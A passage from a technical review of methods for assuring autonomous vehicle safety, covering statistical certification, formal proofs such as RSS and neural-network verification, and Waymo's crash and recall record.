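A more recent method certifies a set of starting states, such as the combinations of speed and distance from which a car is supposed to be able to stop. Engineers usually calculate such a set from a simplified model of the vehicle. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) estimate how often starting from this set leads to failure in a more realistic simulator, and put an upper bound on that probability.

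Failures tend to cluster near the edge of the set. To find them, the program uses earlier runs to fit a surrogate model, an approximation that takes little compute. The model predicts the probability that a run from a given start will fail, and how uncertain that prediction is. The program usually begins the next run where the probability is close to one half or the prediction is very uncertain, and occasionally at a random point. It then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures.

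The final runs come from a defensive mixture,

q(x) = αs(x) + (1 − α)m(x),

where s covers the predicted failure region and m is the ordinary distribution of starting states. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α)m(x), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If α is 0.15, the largest possible weight is about 1.18, in contrast to the 150 trillion in the worked example.

Because the weights have a known limit, Dietrich and colleagues can prove a bound for any finite number of runs N. With a probability of at least 1 − β,

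p ≤ Z̄ + √[2V ln(2/β)/N] + 7W ln(2/β)/[3(N − 1)],

where Z̄ is the average weighted result and V its variance as measured in the test. A good surrogate makes V small, so the square-root term nearly vanishes and the margin above Z̄ shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N. With plain sampling it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Ten times as many runs therefore reduce the margin about tenfold instead of threefold.

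The method was tested on a simulated car that has to brake behind another vehicle. The starting set came from a model that assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s², a mismatch much like the wet-road problem with reachable sets. In 100 million plain simulation runs, 0.845% of starts led to a collision. The new bound approached this figure at close to the predicted rate, while the standard bound from plain sampling approached it more slowly and erratically.

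The other test involved a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the standard one was 1.43%, both at 99.9999% confidence. The true value was about 1.37%. The surrogate had missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because most runs came from the ordinary distribution. Neither test involved a learned policy, but the method would work with one because it needs only the outcome of each run.

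In both tests the failures were fairly common, at around 1%. Very rare failures take many more runs to certify because of the last term of the bound. Suppose a tester uses a defensive mixture in the worked example, with half the runs from the bell curve at 4.75 and half from the ordinary distribution. After 540 runs, the last term alone is about 3% at 95% confidence, several thousand times the true probability. That term doesn't fall below one in a million until after more than 17 million runs. About 3 million plain runs without a failure would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure probability is below one in a million.

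A guarantee that assumes nothing about where the failures lie requires many runs when failures are rare. An undiscovered failure region with a probability of one in a million may turn up only once in about a million runs, whichever sampler the tester chooses. Deep-PrAE needs far fewer runs because it makes an assumption about the shape of the failure region, and its guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

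### Errors that no sampler removes

Every method in this section estimates the failure probability under a given disturbance model, and small errors in that model can greatly change the estimated probability of rare events. If the sensor error in the single-region example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the true failure probability is 7.9 in a million instead of 1.0. The importance sampler would still report 1.0 in a million with an error of 10%, because that error measures only sampling variation.

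The behaviour of other drivers is harder to model than sensor noise. O'Kelly and colleagues and Feng and colleagues learned models of it from recordings of real traffic, but recordings contain very few of the extreme manoeuvres that cause crashes, so the models are least reliable for those manoeuvres. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could cause overconfidence in a system. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can still find dangerous situations efficiently if the model is somewhat wrong. That is a good reason to use the search for finding faults, but the estimated failure rate still depends on the model's accuracy.

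A model can also leave out whole causes of failure. The car in Feng and colleagues' main simulation crashed about 0.6 times per million miles, compared with the 1.9 crashes they quote for average American drivers. The simulation included other vehicles on a motorway but no pedestrians, bad weather or roadworks, so this comparison doesn't show that the car is three times as safe as a person. Feng and colleagues say their method could include conditions such as weather with enough data.

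The simulator may also respond differently from the real world. Norden and colleagues estimated from simulation that OpenPilot fails once per 1,250 miles. The system had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, which would mean about 8,000 failures at that rate, yet they knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Drivers supervise OpenPilot and may have prevented most crashes, or the simulation may have made driving harder than it is. More simulated runs would not show which explanation is right.

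The definition of failure affects the result. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, so a sideswipe scored as more dangerous than a frontal or rear-end collision, and their sampler produced many sideswipes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that publish failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates reflect the real world. It also describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the other 48 differed from them only in objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive.

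A researcher at the assurance company DNV helped develop the certification of starting states. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the company states that the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the distribution of operating conditions is right. Both conditions depend on what real roads are like, so testers have to check them with measurements from outside the simulator.

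## Mathematical proofs about a finished policy

A statistical test always leaves some chance that it has missed a kind of failure. A proof can rule a failure out, but only if someone has first defined that failure exactly, within a model of the car and its surroundings. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition has to come first for robots in general, because behaving "as desired" is ambiguous. No policy can guarantee the most obvious property, that the car never collides with anything, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop other drivers from hitting it.

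In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set out to prove the weaker claim that the car never causes a collision. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

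### The following-distance rule

The best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a or less during that time and can then brake at b or more. The front car never brakes harder than B. The formula describes the worst case under these assumptions, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car is still accelerating.

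Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this value, the rear car must carry out the "proper response", which means braking at b or more once the response time is over. The proof is by induction, like the one for RTS. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and when it first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room for the proper response.

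*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule reduces future safety to a condition that a program can check now. The rule applies however the car makes its decisions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats each vehicle as a black box, and a simple, verified program takes control whenever the condition fails, much like the safety layers used in training. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for two cars driving in the same direction and for two cars approaching each other.

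### What the rule leaves out

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. A developer can guard against this by choosing a larger B. But if B is infinite, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the gap grows to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

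*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the rule and lists physical effects that the formula includes only if someone adjusts the braking values. Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, supported the project. A 10% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s² and raises the safe gap in the example to about 55 metres. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for instance if the front car brakes on a cleared track while the one behind is on ice.

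They also found that the formula can underestimate the safe gap because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², while the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s, holds that speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 10 metres. With a gap of 12 metres, the stopping distances would put the rear car 2 metres behind the front one, but the cars would collide before they stopped. They need a gap of about 15.3 metres to avoid touching. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover it.

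In their table, the safe gap between two cars depends heavily on road conditions. At 25 m/s, it ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent grip and the front one has little, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front one could stop almost at once. A car that always kept the largest gap would be impractical in traffic.

### A proof for a neural highway controller

A proof of the distance rule doesn't show that any particular network obeys it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried to show that a network driving in a single motorway lane obeys the rule. KeYmaera X is proof software for systems that combine a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion.

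Their model has two cars on a straight lane. The other car can choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The network's car makes a decision at least every T seconds, and its braking strength may vary but never falls below b. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit. When the network's car is behind, an acceleration a is usually safe if

gap > v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²) − v_o²/(2B),

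where v is its speed and v_o the other car's. This means that the car could follow the choice for T seconds, brake at b, and still stop behind the other car. Separate conditions cover a car that is already braking hard or will stop within T seconds.

With the numbers from the RSS example and T = 0.5 s, the car needs a gap of more than 40.4 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s². This is the same as before, because the two formulas are rearrangements of each other. The car needs 35 metres to hold its speed and 25 metres if it brakes immediately. At 38 metres, it may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 30 metres it has to slow down.

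The theorem has the form

safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision.

The asterisk stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that "no collision" holds after every possible run. To prove this, Prebet and colleagues use an invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. Its central part is that the car could still stop in time if it braked now, which in the example means a gap of more than 25 metres. The invariant is true at the start, every permitted action preserves it, and braking is always permitted. Every round therefore begins with the same guarantee, however long the trip.

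Prebet and colleagues connected the theorem to a real network using a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), which gave the first sound proof of safety over unlimited time for a specific network-controlled system. The highway network has one output each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest value. A program called NCubeV checks every situation that satisfies the invariant, looking for one where the network's output is a forbidden action. If there are none, the theorem applies to the network, which then needs no safety layer.

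Both of the networks that Prebet and colleagues trained failed this check.

| Network | Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car | Regions with forbidden actions | Crashes reproduced in normal traffic | Crashes reproduced behind a hard-braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 996 | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 0 | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The first network had trained in traffic that seldom braked hard. When Prebet and colleagues added a safety layer, its crashes behind a hard-braking car fell from 996 to zero. They trained the second network in traffic that often braked suddenly. It passed all 1,000 random tests, but NCubeV still found thousands of situations in which it could crash. This is good evidence that verification can find faults that 1,000 random tests would miss.

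The simulator's results sometimes contradicted the theorem. In 221 of the cases in which the second network crashed, the simulated car also crashed when it made an emergency stop instead, which is impossible under the theorem. This happened because the simulator calculated the cars' motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, the emergency stop prevented the crash, but in almost all of these cases the network still crashed. The mismatch was more serious for the networks supplied with the simulator, because their "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond by speeding up towards 15. The theorem didn't apply to those networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones.

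The model is also much simpler than a motorway. The car measures all positions and speeds exactly, and changes its acceleration instantly. The network receives data on up to three further cars, and the check assumes that each car ahead is slower than the one in front of it. The model has no bends, lane changes or pedestrians.

### Verifying a network's outputs directly

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. For any given set of units at zero, the rest of the calculation is linear arithmetic. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so a verification tool has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

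Marabou is an open-source tool of this kind. The user specifies a range of inputs and a range of unwanted outputs. Marabou either finds an input that produces an unwanted output or proves that none exists, in which case it returns "unsatisfiable". In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied it to an agent that parks a simulated car with a 96% success rate. The agent receives 61 lidar distances and some data about the car from each of five successive moments, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

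They took one moment from each of three successful runs and defined two dangerous outputs for each. With a parked car on either side of the space, the agent must not accelerate hard while steering sharply left or right. With a car behind, it must not reverse at low or high throttle. With two cars on the left, it must not turn sharply. All six checks returned "unsatisfiable".

These results are weaker than they sound, because each check covered a single recorded input. The network gives only one output for a given input, so running it once would have answered the same question. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. They also tested 1,000 noisy versions of each moment at every noise level, and in one case up to 11% of them produced the forbidden acceleration. With very strong noise, the agent often stayed where it was, which is safer. The noisy versions were random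 samples, so this part of the study is a test and proves nothing about inputs that were not drawn.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did check ranges, using networks that steer from camera images. At points along two simulated roads, they captured one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two,

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear),

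so that s = 0 is clear weather and s = 1 the full condition. The verifier calculates the largest change in steering for any s from 0 to 1.

A toy network shows why the values in between matter. Suppose the change in steering is

1 − ReLU(2s − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2s).

The change is 0 in clear weather and in full fog, but 1 when s is 0.5, so testing only the two extremes would find nothing wrong. The simplest verification method gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 1 and concludes that the change lies between −1 and 1. This range includes every possible value, but also negative values that never occur. If the program analyzes s below and above 0.5 separately, one ReLU is always zero in each half, and the range shrinks to the correct one, 0 to 1. Ghalan and colleagues used a more precise method and divided s into 16 intervals.

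The simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. At 20 mph, a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds, so the limit for the average error over a lap was set at 0.84 degrees. On the motorway, the verifier's verdict matched the result of driving in all six informative cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1.85-second figure was chosen from driving on the same road.

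On the second road, which had tighter corners, a network trained only in clear weather had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 1.01 times the limit in partial fog (s = 0.41). In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the dangerous conditions lay between the test cases. But the car also left its lane in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated errors were within the limit. The average evidently did not reflect some problem there, perhaps a large error on one bend that errors elsewhere cancelled out.

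The verifier also did not certify a network that had trained in all the conditions and drove safely in fog and at night. It found that the average error could exceed the limit by about 20% if the strength of the conditions changed in a particular way from one point on the road to the next. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in exactly the way that causes the largest error.

### Why camera images are hard to verify

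*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies verify systems that work directly from camera images, because images are unstructured and contain so many values. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If a verifier lets each value vary separately by enough to turn day into night, the range mostly contains images that no camera could take, and a network may well fail on some of them. A narrow range, however, excludes night. Ghalan and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing each range to one variable, which also limits what their results cover. They conclude that the main obstacle is describing the disturbance, more than the mathematics.

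Proofs are harder for a moving car because each steering command changes the next image. Engineers have good equations for how a car moves but no reliable ones for what its camera will see. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the car's position and heading, and ten numbers for things like lighting and road texture. A verifier can then calculate every steering command the controller might give for any values of those ten numbers and work out where the car could be one step later. It can repeat this for a fixed number of steps.

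The guarantee has a statistical part as well. Ma and colleagues verified the controller from 2,000 randomly drawn starting states. If a fraction q of them are safe, then with 95% confidence the probability of a safe run is at least

q − √[ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 2,000)] ≈ q − 0.03.

Even if every start passes, the guarantee is therefore only about 97%, and only for the chosen number of steps.

The result assumes that, for every real image, the generator can produce a nearly identical one. Ma and colleagues tested this on images held out from training, and the average error fell quickly as they increased the number of inputs to the generator. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, which a low average doesn't guarantee. A generator trained without images of fallen trees might be unable to produce anything resembling one. The images for the driving tests were also tiny, only 8 by 16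 greyscale pixels. Within these limits, their training method gave much better guarantees than three earlier ones, and they also tried it on a real model car in a miniature city.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also replaces the camera with a learned model. It divides the starting states into cells, searches each one for failures, and tries to prove the remaining cells safe.

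### Verifying a substitute for the whole driving system

QuantiVA approximates the results of driving simulations instead of analyzing the driving network itself. It tests Interfuser, a learned driving system, in CARLA scenarios with adjustable settings for the weather and other road users' movements. For each combination of settings θ, a simulation gives ρ(θ), the smallest distance between the car and another road user. QuantiVA trains a small network f, with two layers of 50 units, to predict this distance. It then finds a margin λ that is at least as large as the difference between the predicted and simulated distances in every sampled run.

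The function f is small enough for a verifier to handle easily. If the verifier proves that f(θ) − λ is at least 0.2 metres for every θ, QuantiVA certifies the scenario. The certificate means that, with 99.9% confidence, Interfuser keeps a distance of at least 0.2 metres in at least 99% of the possible settings.

This confidence comes from the number of samples. If the margin were too small for more than 1% of settings, the chance that 688 independent samples all missed those settings would be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. QuantiVA starts with 1,000 samples and adds more where the predictions are poor. If it can't certify a scenario, it splits the settings in two and tries to certify each half.

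| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking, location 2 | Certified for all settings |
| Following a pedestrian, location 2 | Certified for all settings |
| Emergency braking, location 1 | Certified with the sun in the upper half of its range |
| Following a pedestrian, location 1 | Certified with a high sun and the speed setting in the lower half |
| Pedestrian crossing, location 2 | No violation in the samples, but not certified |
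| Pedestrian crossing, location 1 | Violations found |
| Vehicle cutting in | Violations found |
| Vehicle running a red light | Violations found |

At the first pedestrian crossing, 735 of 2,933 samples violated the required distance. The developers also ran a separate search of up to 14 days for failures in the emergency-braking and pedestrian-following scenarios. It found none in the certified regions. In 3,150 runs of following a pedestrian at location 1, it found six failures, all outside the certified region.

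Poor predictions also helped reveal erratic driving. Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a distant red light, or for one that didn't exist. Because a stationary car rarely hits anything, a search for collisions would probably have missed this.

The mathematical proof adds less to the guarantee than it may seem to, because if no sample violates the required distance, the samples alone show with the same 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of settings are safe. The developers consider this sampling result weaker because it ignores how the system behaves between samples. But QuantiVA's certificate still allows failures in up to 1% of settings, which would be far too many for emergency braking, and it counts all settings equally however often they occur on real roads. In practice, QuantiVA is closer to a sampling-based certificate than to a proof about Interfuser. It also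 needs a similar amount of computing time, since simulation took an average of 390 hours per scenario and accounted for 99.98% of the total.

### Whether proofs can cover perception and human behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' best argument for proof is that the alternatives are impractical. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and propose a target of one per billion for driverless cars. Road testing against that target would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and in principle the developer would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crashes may miss those the next policy causes by confusing human drivers with an odd manoeuvre.

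Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that RSS doesn't prove that the sensors perceive the road correctly, but argue that perception is easier to test than planning. Developers can reuse a recording of a street after each change because its contents don't depend on what the car would have done. Independent sensor systems further reduce the testing needed. If two systems each make a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their approach needs around 100,000 hours of data.

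The argument depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar at the same time, and if it causes even one in a thousand of each system's errors, the two will fail together about once in 32 million hours. Perception can also fail in ordinary conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a test on a real car moving at 10 mph. When a person partly hid a stop sign nine metres away, the system's confidence in what it saw dropped abruptly. Such a drop could make a car stop braking, and a proof that takes the list of detected objects as given would not cover that failure.

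Supporters of RSS have a stronger case on human behaviour. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* argues that nobody can guarantee future safety without assuming something about other vehicles, and that human drivers make such assumptions all the time. A learned policy also relies on them, but they are hidden in its weights. In RSS they are explicit numbers that a regulator can debate and an investigator can check after a crash. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

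Koopman and colleagues object that some of these assumptions are only probably true. The car ahead may have better brakes than the rule allows for, or a falling boulder may stop it instantly. Choosing a limit that usually holds and calling it the worst case hides this uncertainty. Cars can't allow for every possibility either. A child could run out from behind any parked car, but if every car drove as though one were about to, traffic would stop.

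Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry, flat road or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The car estimates which set it is in and becomes more cautious when there are warning signs, such as a ball rolling into the street or a bridge ahead in near-freezing weather. The proofs stay exact, and all the uncertainty is in the choice of set. That choice would have to be extremely reliable, and they left the mathematics of it to later work. Suppose a car mistakes ice for dry road once in 10,000 hours, and one in a thousand of those mistakes ends in a fatal crash. The result is one death in 10 million hours, a tenth of the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers but 100 times their target.

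## Evidence from driverless cars on public roads

Tests on public roads need no disturbance model, because real traffic supplies the disturbances. They also evaluate the sensors, software and car together, so nobody has to show that a simulator is realistic. Their main limitation is the amount of driving they require, since human drivers have a fatal accident only about once in 100 million miles.

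### What a number of miles can show

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, or some other kind of event, and that such events happen at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn is 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the fleet would have had at least a 95% chance of an event, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. Huawei's 200-kilometre drive without an intervention therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one intervention per 67 kilometres.

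The US death rate has recently been about 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 250 to 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. If one person died, the upper bound on the fleet's rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the fleet would need roughly 400 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made famous the calculation of how far driverless cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

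Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo could drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would take 44 years.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which something touched one of its driverless cars on the road, whoever was at fault. The crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires from all operators of such cars.

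The human crash rates come from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles to compare, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that human drivers don't report to the police.

Both rates count crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as those two drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with their crash rate.

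| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The crash counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The ranges treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.)

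Chance therefore can't explain the difference. Nearly half of it comes from junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, at 48%.

The choice of human benchmark creates more uncertainty than chance does, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, 90% below the company's human benchmark of 6.71. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calculated a human rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area, or about 1.9 with Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is about 64% below that adjusted figure. Most of the remaining gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense districts, where people crash more often. The weighting is reasonable because that is where the cars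 drive, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on it.

### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. They dealt with unreported crashes by reading the reports on driverless cars and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than by adding estimated crashes to the human total. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not road crashes, they had 736 cases from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Only 22% were serious enough for a police call, even with the doubtful ones included.

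Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes. In the two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

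The judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo because no US rule requires companies to publish it. Other operators release little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

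Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo's collaboration. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models. No comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers, so the road record doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a careful person.

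### What the record says about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because its cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had 1.1 on average, with a one in three chance of having none. The 3/n upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

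The longer record is more informative, because at the human rate 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any for which the company has not yet obtained a police report. If none was fatal, the record would be strong evidence of a lower rate, since a fleet with the human rate would have only a 1 in 400 chance of no fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the record would not rule out that the cars are no safer than people in this respect, since a fleet with the human rate would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer.

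Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the reconstructions include only crashes that people caused, the test doesn't cover any new kinds that the software might cause.

### Software updates and new places

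The 3/n rule assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises this objection in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Many of the miles in the total come from versions no longer in use. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for a comparison. Both points are right, but pooled miles measure the service's record so far rather than the safety of the current version, which is what a passenger wants to know.

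The pooled rate also hides bad releases. If cars running one release drive 5% of the miles and crash three times as often as the others, the pooled rate rises by only 10%. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents a faulty release, deployed from August 20, 2025 and replaced from November 5. In September, a car running it slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Even millions of safe miles on earlier releases could not have revealed this fault.

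New places cause a similar problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo operates in 13 areas, eight more than the crash analysis covers. The five areas in the analysis have no appreciable snowfall. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

The record also reflects the whole service, including the sensors and the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, so it is not evidence for any particular way of training a driving policy, such as restricting its trajectories.

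### Freeway construction zones

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it happened once on April 11 and five times on April 19 in Phoenix, where cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on the problem. After more cars drove into active construction zones on May 18, the company paused freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, SFist (2026) reported.

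Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began updating their software on June 16, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a perception error, but in the second the software may have detected the closure and still made the wrong choice.

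Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. It said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

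These case reports give no failure rate because they don't include the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. They do show that neither Waymo's testing before release nor the June update had removed the problem. They don't contradict the crash record, because that record excludes freeways and counts only collisions. It would not include a car that drove through a closed lane full of workers without hitting anything.

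A collision check might not have stopped the cars from entering closed lanes, because a plan to drive into an empty lane behind a row of cones can pass every test of distance to other objects. Preventing this requires a rule against entering closed lanes and a perception system that recognises them.

Closures are also a better unit than miles for testing a repair. If the updated software encountered 300 varied closures without entering any, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 1% per closure.

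Waymo also recalled its cars over how they handled flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to SFist, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas about two weeks after that recall because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater. Both recalls identified the problem correctly, but the cars were not yet reliable afterwards.

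### How companies test before release

Before releasing each new combination of software and hardware, Waymo tests the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation against acceptance criteria. Its public safety page only outlines this process. *From Research to Practice* describes industry testing in more detail, but it covers only one company, a long-established carmaker where 21 practitioners took part in the study.

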